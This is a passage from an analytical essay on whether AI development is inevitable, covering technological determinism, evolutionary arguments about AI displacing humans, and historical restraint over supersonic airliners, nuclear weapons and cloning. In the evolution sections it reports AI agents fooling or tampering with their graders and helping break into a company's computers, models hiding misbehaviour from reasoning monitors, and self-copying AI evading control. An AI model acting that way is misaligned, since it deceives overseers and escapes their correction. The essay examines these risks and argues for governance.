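Neff thinks AI, as companies now build it, also has politics of this kind because it concentrates control. She reports that two American companies hold 55% of the world's cloud computing capacity. That is strong evidence about who has power in the industry today, but it does not show that AI requires such concentration. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers set during training, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model. Training the largest models, however, is far more centralised than running smaller ones.

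### Acting before a system gathers momentum

In a 1994 essay that Johnson also reprints, the historian Thomas Hughes used the idea of technological momentum to explain why mature technologies often feel unstoppable even if people shape them. He thought that theories stressing social choice work best for young systems and determinist theories for old ones. As a system grows, investors, engineers, universities, suppliers and customers come to depend on it, so they have reason to keep it going.

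During the First World War, for example, the German chemical company BASF built huge plants that used high pressures and temperatures to make nitrogen compounds for explosives and fertiliser. When the war ended, it had far more capacity than customers wanted, along with engineers whose skills suited little else. Its managers looked for other uses for both. BASF made synthetic methanol in the early 1920s, then put more research money into making petrol from coal than into any other project. The Nazi government, which wanted Germany to do without imports, later contracted for large amounts of that petrol. At each step the existing plant and staff made one choice easier than the others, but chemistry did not dictate the path from fertiliser to Nazi fuel policy.

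People can also create momentum deliberately. Some leading scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, expected production to stop after the war. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, instead expanded uranium plants, founded laboratories and gave research money to universities between 1945 and 1947. By the time others were ready to discuss disarmament, a large industry had reasons to oppose it.

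Hughes insisted that momentum "is not irresistible". American carmakers turned to smaller, cleaner cars in the 1970s, after an oil embargo raised petrol prices, buyers switched to imports and Congress passed pollution and fuel laws. But it took the Great Depression or the decline of the Soviet threat to change the course of other large systems. Someone who wants to change such a system therefore has to act on several parts of it at once, and may still need luck.

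The technology scholar David Collingridge described the resulting problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it cheaply but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and customers depend on it, and changing it has become slow and expensive. One of his examples is lead, which American companies began adding to petrol in the 1920s to stop engines knocking. Governments later had to deal with refineries and millions of cars built around it.

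A calculation with invented costs shows how the two halves of Collingridge's dilemma pull against each other. Suppose changing a technology now costs 1, changing it after it has spread costs 10, and p is the chance that it will turn out to need changing. Waiting then has an expected cost of 10p, so early action is cheaper if p is above 10%. But suppose that, because people know so little, an early change has only a 50% chance of fixing the problem. If it fails, they still have to pay for the late one. Early action then costs

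1 + (0.5 × 10p) = 1 + 5p

This is less than 10p only if p is above 20%. Ignorance weakens the case for acting early, although that case grows stronger as change becomes more expensive. If the technology would also do damage worth 20 before anyone could make the late change, waiting costs 30p. An early fix that fails half the time then costs 1 + 15p, so it is worthwhile if p is above about 7%.

Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve this, so he recommended decisions that people can easily correct, such as keeping several technologies in use so that no single one becomes indispensable. His advice assumes that society can notice a mistake in time to fix it. That assumption would fail for an AI that its makers could not switch off or retrain, even if they had built it slowly.

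### Who gains from calling AI inevitable

Many STS scholars conclude from these histories that calling a technology inevitable lets particular companies and governments avoid justifying their decisions. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum made the same point in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), where he called the myth of inevitability "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience" and added that there are always people making the decisions.

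The Convivial Society's *Manufactured Inevitability and the Need for Courage* applies this to universities. In 2025 Ohio State University made AI part of every student's education, and Purdue University made "AI competency" a graduation requirement. The newsletter criticizes people who call AI inevitable while using money and authority to make sure everyone adopts it. These people may still be sincere, since a university could honestly expect employers to want these skills. But if a thousand universities reasoned this way, they would produce graduates trained to use AI, employers would find it easier to require those skills, and the forecast would have helped to fulfil itself.

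Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026), in *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, call inevitability a "decoy" that distracts from how a small network of companies and investors is gathering money, chips and data centres. They note that supporters can move the promised date of human-level AI without giving up the claim that it is coming. Each delay becomes a reason to invest more. Presenting the future as certain also makes risky business decisions look necessary, and talk of a race with China helps to justify public support. Tudge and Schmitt (2026), in *Acting Upon Us*, make a similar point about jobs. Companies often cut staff because of promised savings from AI that have not yet arrived, and determinism "casts their choices as inevitable".

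Governments have made many of the choices that built the AI industry. In *How the State Built This AI Moment* (The New Atlantis, 2023), Tess Doezema and Nina Frahm argue against the common story that technology advances faster than the law can follow. They point out that since at least 2017 governments have published AI strategies, funded research and offered tax breaks. In May 2023 the US National Science Foundation announced $140 million for seven AI research institutes. At least 26 of the 52 members of the European Union's expert group on AI represented organisations with ties to large technology companies. Even the proposed AI Act aimed partly to give people the confidence to use AI, so that companies would develop more of it.

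State support has become more open since then. Neff writes that Britain's Labour government tied its hopes for growth to an AI plan in January 2025, after a minister suggested that existing AI could raise productivity growth to 5% a year. Vertesi and colleagues add that the second Trump administration has backed new data centres and power supplies at home, as well as exports of American AI.

All this shows that governments played an active part in AI's development, but not that they could have prevented it. The American research institutes' $140 million was small beside the $10 billion that Microsoft reportedly committed to OpenAI the same year. Many governments also backed AI at about the same time, as one would expect if each feared falling behind the others.

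Anyone who holds the political thesis also has to explain why people who gain nothing from AI companies talk in the same way. The journalist Gregg Zachary, writing in Technology and Society, complains that the left-wing American senator Bernie Sanders treats AI as an outside force acting on society. Even so, Sanders is no ally of the industry, and in December 2025 he called for a halt to new data centres.

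Sally Wyatt, an STS scholar, offered a broader explanation in 2008, arguing that technological determinism survives because people outside universities believe it and act on it. A manager who thinks automation is inevitable, for example, buys the machines and retrains or dismisses the staff. To the staff, technology then does seem to have determined what happened. Wyatt therefore wanted scholars to treat such beliefs as part of what they have to explain, rather than just dismiss them as a crude mistake.

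In *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities*, Dotson (2015) builds on Wyatt and Winner. He thinks determinism leads citizens and officials to see government's job as helping people adapt to new technology. Nobody then decides which technologies to have, so technology does shape society and determinism looks true. Dotson's example is the word "agribusiness", which its promoters used in mid-twentieth-century America to present large-scale industrial farming as the next stage of progress. Officials came to favour this kind of farming, and its critics have struggled ever since. But large farming companies also had money and lobbyists, so the example can't show how much of the change was due to presenting industrial farming as progress.

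Dotson also discusses a view that doesn't depend on determinism. Supporters of "permissionless innovation" want the law to allow new technologies by default and deal with problems later. They admit that nobody knows how an invention will turn out but still oppose early control. Persuading them that AI is not inevitable would not address their main reason for opposing it.

### A different bicycle or no bicycle

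Klein and Kleinman summarise what the constructivist cases support in *The Social Construction of Technology*, writing that whatever design finally results, "it could have been different". This claim is about designs, and nothing in the history of the bicycle suggests that Victorian Britain might have decided against pedal-powered vehicles altogether. Nobody there had the power to make that decision. Barnett and his co-founders at Mechanize could accept every detail of Pinch and Bijker's bicycle study and still expect full automation.

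Winner rejected determinism, but he was also one of the sharpest critics of constructivism. In *Upon opening the black box and finding it empty* (1993), he faulted its followers for "an almost total disregard for the social consequences of technological choice". They explained why one design beat another, but not how the winning design then changed people's lives. He also objected that studying the groups that argued over a design misses the people who were never part of the argument. California's farm workers, for instance, had little say in the harvester that replaced them. Paul Rosen raised a related problem when he extended the bicycle study in *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* (1993). He argued that Pinch and Bijker had said too little about how to identify the relevant groups, and had kept the wider society separate from their account of the design.

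Applied to AI, Winner's criticism is that finding many choices in a technology's development does not show that most people got to make any. Millions of users have found uses for chatbots that the makers never planned, but far fewer people decide whether a company trains the next model. According to the University of Sussex's *Sussex academics challenge tech‑driven futures in a UNESCO think‑piece* (2026), Adrian Smith and Andy Stirling argue that power over technological choices shapes the future, and that the interests holding this power find it convenient when technological change looks predetermined. They want more public participation and support for a wider range of technologies. Those remedies would give more people a say, but they would not remove the pressure from rival countries.

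The claim that AI development is inevitable may be true even if it benefits the people who make it. Showing who gains from the claim is a good reason to check it, but checking it requires looking at what drives AI development. Vertesi and colleagues do some of this when they trace the investments that tie AI companies together. Their wider theory is harder to test. They argue that safety research, calls for regulation and even efforts to consult affected communities can all strengthen the industry. If opposition and support both count as help, it is difficult to say what evidence would count against the theory. They also argue that people can still disrupt the industry's networks while companies are assembling them, and events could confirm or refute that claim.

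### What is left to slow, steer or refuse

The histories leave most room for steering, but they don't all leave it at the same moment or to the same people.

| Case or argument | Slowing | Steering | Refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bicycle | Little evidence either way | Wide room while designs still compete | People can drop a design if another meets the same need |
| Missile accuracy | Possible if buyers stop paying for improvement | Buyers' goals decide what engineers improve | Improvement can stop at "good enough", unless a rival sets the standard |
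| Winner's drift | Gives the public time to decide before it has to adapt | Possible if the technology suits several kinds of society | The remedy if it suits only one, and people reject that one |
| Momentum | Easiest before the large investments | Possible later through pressure on many parts at once | Difficult once many institutions depend on the system |
| Collingridge's dilemma | Useful if people learn faster than they become dependent | Works best with designs that people can change cheaply | Makes sense for anything nobody could correct |
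| Inevitability as politics | Governments can withdraw their support | Opens companies' choices to public argument | Identifies who would have to refuse, not whether they would |

Hughes and Collingridge together suggest that a pause in AI development could make later control harder if it left data centre construction untouched. If governments stopped companies from training larger models but let them go on building data centres, officials would know more about the risks when the pause ended. But they would also face an industry with more money at stake, more workers and more idle machines to put to use, much like BASF after the war. Limiting new data centres as well would avoid this problem, but it would delay AI's ordinary uses.

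The bicycle example offers more support for refusing superintelligence than for refusing AI in general. Cyclists abandoned the high-wheeler but kept cycling, because the lower bicycle gave them the speed they wanted at less risk. People might likewise give up superintelligence if more limited systems could supply most of the medicine, software and wealth they want from it. The comparison works well for patients and office workers, but much less well for a government that wants superintelligence in order to be stronger than its rivals. A limited system would meet that government's need only if its rivals accepted the same limits.

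## Does evolution make succession by AI inevitable?

Cyclists chose between bicycles, and air forces chose how accurate their missiles had to be, but natural selection can happen without anyone choosing. If it also acts on AI, people may have less control over what AI becomes than the history of bicycles and missiles suggests. And if evolution always leads to greater intelligence, laws may only postpone humanity's replacement by machines. There are good reasons to think selection can act on AI, but very few to think evolution always leads to greater intelligence.

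### What natural selection needs

In 1970 the geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions. Individuals must differ, offspring must resemble their parents, and some individuals must leave more offspring than others because of their differences. When a patient takes an antibiotic, for example, a few of the bacteria may carry a gene that protects them. Those bacteria survive, their descendants inherit the gene, and resistance spreads.

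These conditions don't require DNA or even living things. Some theorists would relax them further. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* (2026) uses simulations to argue that selection can occur among things that never reproduce.

AI meets all three conditions, though in a different way from bacteria.

| Condition | Bacteria | AI systems today |
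|---|---|---|
| Variation | Mutations, and genes picked up from other bacteria | Companies train models on different data, and customers adapt them to different jobs |
| Inheritance | Each cell copies its DNA | Developers copy a model's weights exactly, and reuse code, data and training methods in the next model |
| Differences in reproduction | Some cells survive and divide more than others | Companies run more copies of models that sell and retire those that don't |

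People do most of the selecting among AI systems. Engineers decide which version to release, customers decide what to pay for, and regulators can forbid a product. Engineers also plan many of the differences between versions, and they can copy a rival's good idea within months, whereas animal species generally can't copy each other's traits.

### Hendrycks's argument

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that these conditions are enough to make AI dangerous. His argument has five steps:

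1. AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, so selection will act on it.
2. Competition between companies and between armed forces will push people to give AI more decisions and check fewer of them.
3. Selection tends to favour selfishness, which here means behaviour that spreads a thing's own information at the expense of others.
4. The mechanisms that produce altruism in nature won't protect humans from AI.
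5. The most influential AIs will therefore tend to be selfish, and if they are far more capable than people, people could lose control of the future.

Selfishness in this sense requires no bad intentions. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by rivals. The mothers are then ready to mate again sooner, so genes for sparing the cubs would soon become rare. Hendrycks imagines one company telling its AI agents never to break the law, and another telling its agents not to get caught. The second company's agents have more options, so they will usually earn more, and other companies will copy them.

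Hendrycks's fourth step deals with the ways in which animals evolve to help each other. Animals may return favours, but he expects people to have little to offer a far more capable AI. Animals also help relatives. Biologists summarise this in Hamilton's rule, which says that selection favours helping a relative when

r × B > C

Under Hamilton's rule, evolution favors helping a relative when rB > C, where r is how closely the two are related, B is what the relative gains, and C is what the helper loses. Humans and AI share no ancestry, so r is zero, and no benefit to humans is large enough to satisfy the rule. Groups whose members cooperate can also outcompete other groups, but Hendrycks thinks groups made up only of AIs would eventually do better than groups that included people.

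Hendrycks makes one of the most detailed evolutionary arguments that AI could displace humans, but he does not welcome that outcome and treats the risk as a reason to govern AI. He rejects the idea that evolution amounts to progress, pointing out that it left humans with a taste for sugar and fat that now makes many of them ill. He adds that unchecked selection could trap AIs in endless conflict. He wants governments to regulate AI as strictly as aircraft and to sign treaties limiting its risks.

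### Domesticated or feral

The third step is the weakest, because what selection favours depends on who is selecting. *The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, compares AI to dogs. Dog breeding meets all of Lewontin's conditions, yet it has made many breeds meek and obedient, because people kill dogs that bite, or keep them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI is domesticated in the same sense, since humans decide which systems to copy. They don't claim that this makes AI safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could develop AI to kill, but such an AI would be dangerous because its makers wanted it to be. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI would be a grave danger if it went feral, copying itself and competing for resources without human supervision.

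*Evolvable AI*, an April 2026 paper by the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels, draws a similar line between "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they don't. Programmers have built small digital ecosystems on purpose. In one called Tierra, short programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, and parasites soon evolved among them. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a more recent system, coding agents rewrite their own code, but only those that do well on tests chosen by people produce further versions. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry therefore counts this system as breeding.

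Müller and his co-authors doubt that breeders will stay in control. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* summarises two of their reasons. First, farmers bred animals for traits that didn't make them harder to control, whereas AI companies select for intelligence, which could help an AI deceive people and escape. Second, any imperfect attempt to control reproduction favours whatever can evade it, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

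Boudry replies that chess programs now play far better than any grandmaster and are no harder to control. He also points out that defenders have fought computer viruses for decades without a catastrophe. The chess comparison is weak, because a chess program can only choose moves, while current AI agents write software and use the internet. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a 2026 test at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents spent much of their effort on understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of them helped break into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents didn't inherit this behaviour from a long line of selfish ancestors, so it supports Boudry's view that today's AI isn't yet evolving in the wild. But it also shows that AI can become hard to control without evolving in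 the wild.

In July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) added in *Reply to Boudry* that breeders of complex AI can judge it only by its behaviour, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or by exploiting security weaknesses in other computers. They accept that this is not yet evolution. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* (2022) sets a stricter condition, arguing that computers cannot succeed humans until they can replicate without any human help and keep getting better at it. AI is still far from that, since a program that copies itself onto a stolen server depends on people to make the chips and run the power stations.

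The two sides disagree about how close the danger is, but they largely agree about what to do. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, supports his opponents' proposal to ban the release of AI agents that can replicate themselves. The ban would prohibit one narrow kind of AI, and enforcing it would require defining that kind. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to measure how capable an AI system is of evolving before deciding whether to control its replication.

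### Would AI be a major transition?

People who call AI the next stage of evolution sometimes borrow a more precise idea from biology, the major transition. In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, a co-author of *Evolvable AI*, described a small number of changes that transformed how life is organised. Separate genes joined into chromosomes, single cells formed animals and plants, and solitary insects formed colonies. In most of these transitions, things that had reproduced independently could afterwards reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. Others, such as the origin of human language, created a new way of passing on information.

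Szathmáry, quoted by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, warns that AI able to evolve could bring about a new major transition by replacing or dominating humans. AI passes on information in a new way, because a model can be copied exactly, along with everything it has learned. But replacement fits poorly with the other half of the definition, in which separate organisms join into a larger whole. The ancestors of mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply most of its energy, were free-living bacteria. When another cell took them in, they became part of it, and both lines of descent continued. An AI that wiped out humans would not have joined with them in this way.

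The evolutionary biologist Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, describes how humans and AI could begin to evolve as a unit. People's personal AI devices would learn from them throughout their lives and affect how many children they had. If parents copied the contents of their devices onto their children's, each family would pass on its genes and its AI together. Selection could then begin to act on the combination, as it acts on a cell together with its mitochondria. Rainey and Hochberg (2025) develop the idea in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, and *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, describes it as still speculative. Humans would survive this kind of transition, though perhaps with less independence.

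Calling something a major transition also doesn't make it inevitable. As far as biologists can tell, complex cells with mitochondria evolved only once, after simpler cells had been the only cells on Earth for well over a billion years.

### Contingency, convergence and the "next stage"

Biologists have long argued about how much of life's history had to happen. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould described strange animals preserved in the Burgess Shale, a bed of rock in Canada about 500 million years old. Many belonged to groups that later died out, and Gould thought that an observer at the time could not have predicted which would survive. He concluded that if we could replay the tape of life, nothing like humans would probably evolve again.

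Simon Conway Morris, who did some of the research Gould relied on, came to the opposite view. In *Life's Solution* (2003) he collected examples of convergence, in which distant relatives evolve the same solution to a problem. Octopuses and humans, for example, have similar camera-like eyes, although their last common ancestor had no such eye. Conway Morris argued that good solutions are few, so they evolve repeatedly, and that something like human intelligence was bound to appear eventually.

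The biologist Richard Lenski has come close to rerunning evolution. In 1988 he started twelve identical populations of the bacterium *E. coli* and let them evolve separately. All twelve evolved faster growth, as Conway Morris would expect. But only one evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen, after more than 30,000 generations. When Lenski's team restarted that population from frozen samples, the ability evolved again only in bacteria from later generations, which apparently already carried a helpful mutation. This suggests that some outcomes of evolution are nearly certain while others depend on accidents.

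If Gould was right, nobody can be confident that evolution leads to AI. If Conway Morris was right, intelligence was likely to appear, and perhaps so were machines that imitate it. Such convergence would resemble the simultaneous inventions that the founders of Mechanize cite as evidence for their tech tree. But convergence concerns what evolves, while the successor narrative also depends on a claim about what disappears. Eyes evolved many times without driving out eyeless creatures. Some fish that settled in dark caves even lost their eyes, because eyes take energy to maintain and were no longer useful.

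Natural selection doesn't move life up through a series of stages, as the phrase "next stage" suggests. It favours whatever leaves the most copies in present conditions, which may be something simpler. Tapeworms, for example, have lost their guts. In *Full House* (1996), Gould explained how the most complex living things could become more complex over time even if evolution didn't favour complexity. Because life began about as simple as it could be, random changes in either direction would still make a few lineages much more complex, while most stayed simple. Bacteria are still the most numerous cellular organisms on Earth.

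AI models keep becoming more capable because the people who pay for them reward capability, just as missiles became more accurate because the people who paid for them rewarded accuracy. AI's funders could start rewarding something else.

### How a law changes what selection favours

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a change in rewards could matter. Suppose that 1% of the AI agents in use are of a kind that breaks the law when it expects to get away with it. These agents finish more tasks, so their numbers grow 1.2 times as fast as those of other agents in each generation, meaning each round of new versions. They start at a ratio of 1 to 99, and after t generations the ratio is

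(1/99) × 1.2^t

This reaches 1, so that half of all agents are lawbreakers, after about 25 generations.

If inspectors find and withdraw a quarter of the lawbreaking agents in each generation, the lawbreakers' relative growth rate falls to 1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9, and their share drops from 1% to 0.1% in about 22 generations. The same kind of agent now becomes rarer because its environment has changed. That environment includes laws, buyers, insurers and courts. The 22 generations take 11 years if companies release new versions twice a year, and about five months if they release them weekly.

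If the inspectors start only once lawbreakers make up half of all agents, the lawbreakers' share takes about 66 generations to fall to 0.1%, three times as long as with an earlier start.

The same arithmetic shows why Müller and his co-authors worry about imperfect control. Suppose some lawbreaking agents hide so well that inspectors catch only 10% of them in each generation. Their relative growth rate is 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08, so they spread despite the rule. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment in which researchers penalised AI models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour rather than stop.

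Even so, control doesn't have to be perfect in this example. Inspectors only need to catch more than a sixth of the best-hidden agents in each generation, because 1.2 × 5/6 = 1. The demand for complete control makes more sense for AI that copies itself. If the number of copies doubled every hour, defenders would have to remove more than half of them every hour to stop the program spreading.

Rewards can also change what selection favours. Lo and Zhao used a mathematical model to test Butler's idea that dependence on people would make machines treat them well. Copies of the same AI share weights and infrastructure, so one fault can disable many of them at once. If people mainly restore the kinds of AI that have helped them, those kinds are more likely to recover, so selection can favour helpfulness even though it uses resources.

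This reward can take the place of shared ancestry in Hamilton's rule, where r then measures how accurately people direct their help. If helping humans reduces an AI lineage's growth by 1 unit and restoration adds 3, evolution favours helping only when r is above one third. But Lo and Zhao find that the advantage disappears if people can't tell helpful AI from unhelpful AI, or if AI becomes able to restore itself. They also find that good behaviour established through controls can erode once the controls end.

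### Selection among firms and states

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks responds that people who seem to be in charge of AI often choose whatever keeps them competitive. A company that develops obedient but slower AI may lose its customers to one that doesn't. A country with strict rules may fall behind one with weak rules, for the same reasons that rival states race each other. Selection then acts on the companies and countries developing AI as well as on the AI itself.

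The same formula applies to countries. Suppose that countries with strict rules start with 90% of the world's AI agents, and that the number in countries with weak rules grows 1.05 times as fast. The strict countries might keep lawbreaking agents rare at home, yet after about 45 generations they would have only half the world's agents. If the advantage were only 1%, this would take about 220 generations. Lo and Zhao identify a related problem among individuals. Checking AI takes effort, but everyone benefits from better-behaved AI, so people who leave the checking to others tend to do better.

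This is the best reply to the claim that laws can steer AI's evolution, but it doesn't show that weak rules must win. American airlines compete fiercely, yet Hendrycks himself reports that deaths in US commercial aviation fell by 95% over twenty years. Regulations such as the two-pilot rule bind every airline, and passengers avoid airlines that crash. Strict countries could also make weak rules a handicap by refusing to buy AI made under them, if this slowed the other countries' growth by more than about 5%.

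Darwin's theory also fits states poorly. They rarely die, they don't have offspring, and they can copy a neighbour's strict law as easily as its weak one. A country that acts alone can still lose out to competitors, which is why Hendrycks urges companies and rival governments to cooperate on an unprecedented scale. If every country able to build advanced AI joined an agreement and kept to it, no country with weak rules would be left to outgrow the others.

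## Technologies that were refused or stopped

Governments have not yet agreed to limit advanced AI, so the best evidence about whether people can hold back a technology that somebody badly wants comes from earlier technologies. The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by the research group AI Impacts, counts a case only if someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology and gave it up because of harm to others. This strict definition is meant to answer the objection that past cases prove little because people abandon unprofitable technologies anyway. It excludes, for example, an airline that rejects a plane because it would lose money.

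### The supersonic airliner

In June 1963 President John F. Kennedy committed the US government to developing a supersonic transport (SST), an airliner that flies faster than sound. *The Supersonic Transport*, a chapter of the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel's book *Advice and Dissent* (1974), describes how the aircraft industry, the federal aviation agencies and the Air Force all wanted the plane. They generally saw it as the next inevitable advance in air travel, and they feared losing the market to the Soviet Union or to Britain and France, which were already developing Concorde. Several years later, Time quoted Najeeb Halaby, the president of Pan American World Airways, as saying that the supersonics were coming "as surely as tomorrow" and that people would be flying in them by 1980.

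The plane's economics were poor from the start. The Stanford Research Institute, which supplied Kennedy's market estimates, had found no economic justification for the programme. As Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tried to make the plane profitable, its design weight rose from 350,000 pounds to 750,000, and its expected sonic boom grew stronger. A sonic boom is the shock wave from a supersonic plane. People hear it as an explosion across a strip tens of miles wide wherever the plane flies faster than sound. In 1964 the FAA tested public tolerance by subjecting Oklahoma City to eight booms a day for five months. More than 15,000 people complained, and only 73% of residents polled thought they could learn to live with the booms.

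Kennedy had named three dangers that might justify changing or ending the project: technical problems engineers couldn't solve, bad economics, and booms that disturbed the public too much. Primack and von Hippel judge that all three had happened by 1969. President Richard Nixon commissioned two reviews that year. Both were unfavourable, and one recommended ending the contracts. Nixon went ahead anyway, explaining, "I want the United States to continue to lead the world in air transport." Poor economics alone did not stop the project, because the government was willing to pay for it.

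Opponents of the supersonic transport (SST) had to stop it politically. William Shurcliff, a Harvard physicist, co-founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967 and ran it in his evenings and weekends, sending newspapers maps of the "bang zones" beneath likely routes. A later coalition persuaded fifteen prominent economists, from Milton Friedman on the right to John Kenneth Galbraith on the left, to publish statements against the plane. Environmental groups made it an issue in the 1970 elections. In March 1971, after the government had spent nearly a billion dollars on the plane, the House voted to end funding, and the Senate refused by 51 votes to 46 to restore it, according to Voteview's *92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 23*. Clinton Anderson, a senator who had supported the plane, explained in Time's *How the SST Died* that his mail had run heavily against it.

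Historians disagree about what decided the vote. Primack and von Hippel think that noise first drew national attention to the plane, but that Congress withdrew its support mainly because it had better uses for the money. Suisman, in *The Great Boomdoggle*, credits the opponents' victory mainly to the sonic boom. The sceptic can point to Concorde, which Britain and France did build and which carried passengers from 1976 to 2003. But only their two state airlines bought it, and the American plane would probably have lost money too. A former head of the FAA told Congress that even airline executives wished the American plane "would go away," Time reported. The 1971 vote shows that a country can drop a prestige project while its rivals continue, but it doesn't show that a country will give up a profitable technology.

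The ban that followed is better evidence of deliberate restraint. In 1973 the FAA prohibited civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States without special permission. Boom Supersonic, which has an interest in the matter because it makes supersonic aircraft, accepts in *Why hasn't airline travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?* that the plane of the 1960s had little hope of making a profit. It argues that the ban then ruined the business case for small supersonic jets, because business jets fly 75% of their miles over land. Smithsonian Magazine also calls the lack of permission to fly over land a "huge roadblock" for the quieter designs developed later. Nobody knows whether those jets would have made money, because the law stopped companies from finding out.

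In June 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land within 180 days. The White House's *Leading the World in Supersonic Flight* cites American leadership in aviation, much the same reason that Kennedy and Nixon gave. The FAA missed the deadline by seven months and published only a proposal in July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*. FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) would let planes exceed the speed of sound if the pressure wave that reaches the ground stays below 0.11 pounds per square foot. The booms over Oklahoma City averaged 1.3, about twelve times as much, so the rule would still prohibit the noise that people originally objected to. The FAA aims to finish the rule by mid-2027, when the ban will be about 54 years old.

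### The spread of nuclear weapons

Few countries have nuclear weapons, and commercial failure cannot explain why, because governments do not build them for profit. In March 1963, when four countries had the bomb, President Kennedy told reporters that 15, 20 or 25 might have it in the 1970s. Today nine do: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

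Kennedy said this could happen unless efforts to prevent it succeeded, not that it was inevitable, and he was arguing for a nuclear test ban treaty. He was not exaggerating how many countries were interested. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that governments undertook or considered. Ten countries have built a bomb, including South Africa, which made six and dismantled them around 1990. That leaves 21 to 28 that stopped before building one, though some never got beyond discussion.

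The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main treaty on nuclear weapons, came into force in 1970. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections, and the nuclear powers that belong to it promise to work towards disarmament. Nearly every country has joined. India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal before it first tested a bomb. This pattern could mean that the treaty worked, or that only countries with no strong wish for a bomb signed it. To separate the two explanations, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu adjusted statistically in 2016 for what made countries likely to join, and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The adjustment can't capture every private intention, but the result is evidence that the treaty itself had some effect.

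Alliances probably did more to restrain the countries most able to build a bomb. West Germany, Japan and South Korea all had American protection, which made their own bomb less useful and which the United States could threaten to withdraw. South Korea began a secret programme in the early 1970s, after Nixon pulled out some American troops, and dropped it when the United States cast doubt on the whole alliance. American officials made Taiwan stop in the 1970s, and again in 1988 after a Taiwanese nuclear scientist defected with evidence. Sweden, which was not a formal ally, studied the bomb for about two decades and had the industry to make one. It gave up partly because the public objected, partly because its armed forces preferred to spend the money on other weapons, and partly because many Swedes expected American help in a war anyway.

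Export controls came later and mostly delayed the spread of nuclear weapons. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and the main exporting countries responded by agreeing on what they would not sell. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan evaded such rules. He took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, where he had worked, and his network later sold the technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Libya never got its equipment working and gave it up in 2003.

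These measures worked together, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. Inspections could reveal a programme, allies could then threaten to withdraw protection, and export controls slowed the programme enough for the threat to come in time. A government also has more reason to build a bomb if it expects its neighbours to, so each country that refrained made it easier for the next to do the same.

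The founders of Mechanize treat nuclear weapons as their best precedent, and they are right about the great powers. The United States, the Soviet Union and China all built the bomb, and none has given it up. But the precedent fails for dozens of rich or technically skilled countries that could have built one and didn't, although Japan and West Germany had not fully renounced nuclear weapons, since they relied on American ones. The nuclear record shows that rivals can keep a decisive technology in few hands for more than fifty years, but not that they can prevent it from being built at all.

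The restraint also needs constant maintenance. In polls, a majority of South Koreans regularly favour their country having nuclear weapons, and support tends to be highest when people doubt that the United States would defend them.

### Cloned people and edited embryos

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Many people expected a cloned human to follow within a few years. Lee Silver, a biologist at Princeton, argued in *Remaking Eden* (1997) that governments could not stop cloning or the genetic enhancement of children, because parents would want them and a global market would supply them. A few doctors announced that they would clone a baby for infertile couples. In 2002 a company linked to a religious group claimed to have cloned a baby, but it never produced evidence.

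Nearly thirty years after the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep, no cloned person is known to exist. Many countries banned reproductive cloning soon after her birth, and the United Nations General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against it in 2005. The United States never passed a federal ban, so law isn't the whole explanation. Cloning was also dangerous. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and a similar success rate in humans would have meant many miscarriages and probably the births of very sick children. Chinese scientists produced healthy cloned monkeys in 2017, which suggests that the technical obstacles are shrinking, but there was no rush to try the method on people. Infertile couples usually had other ways of having a child, so few people wanted cloning and restraint was easy.

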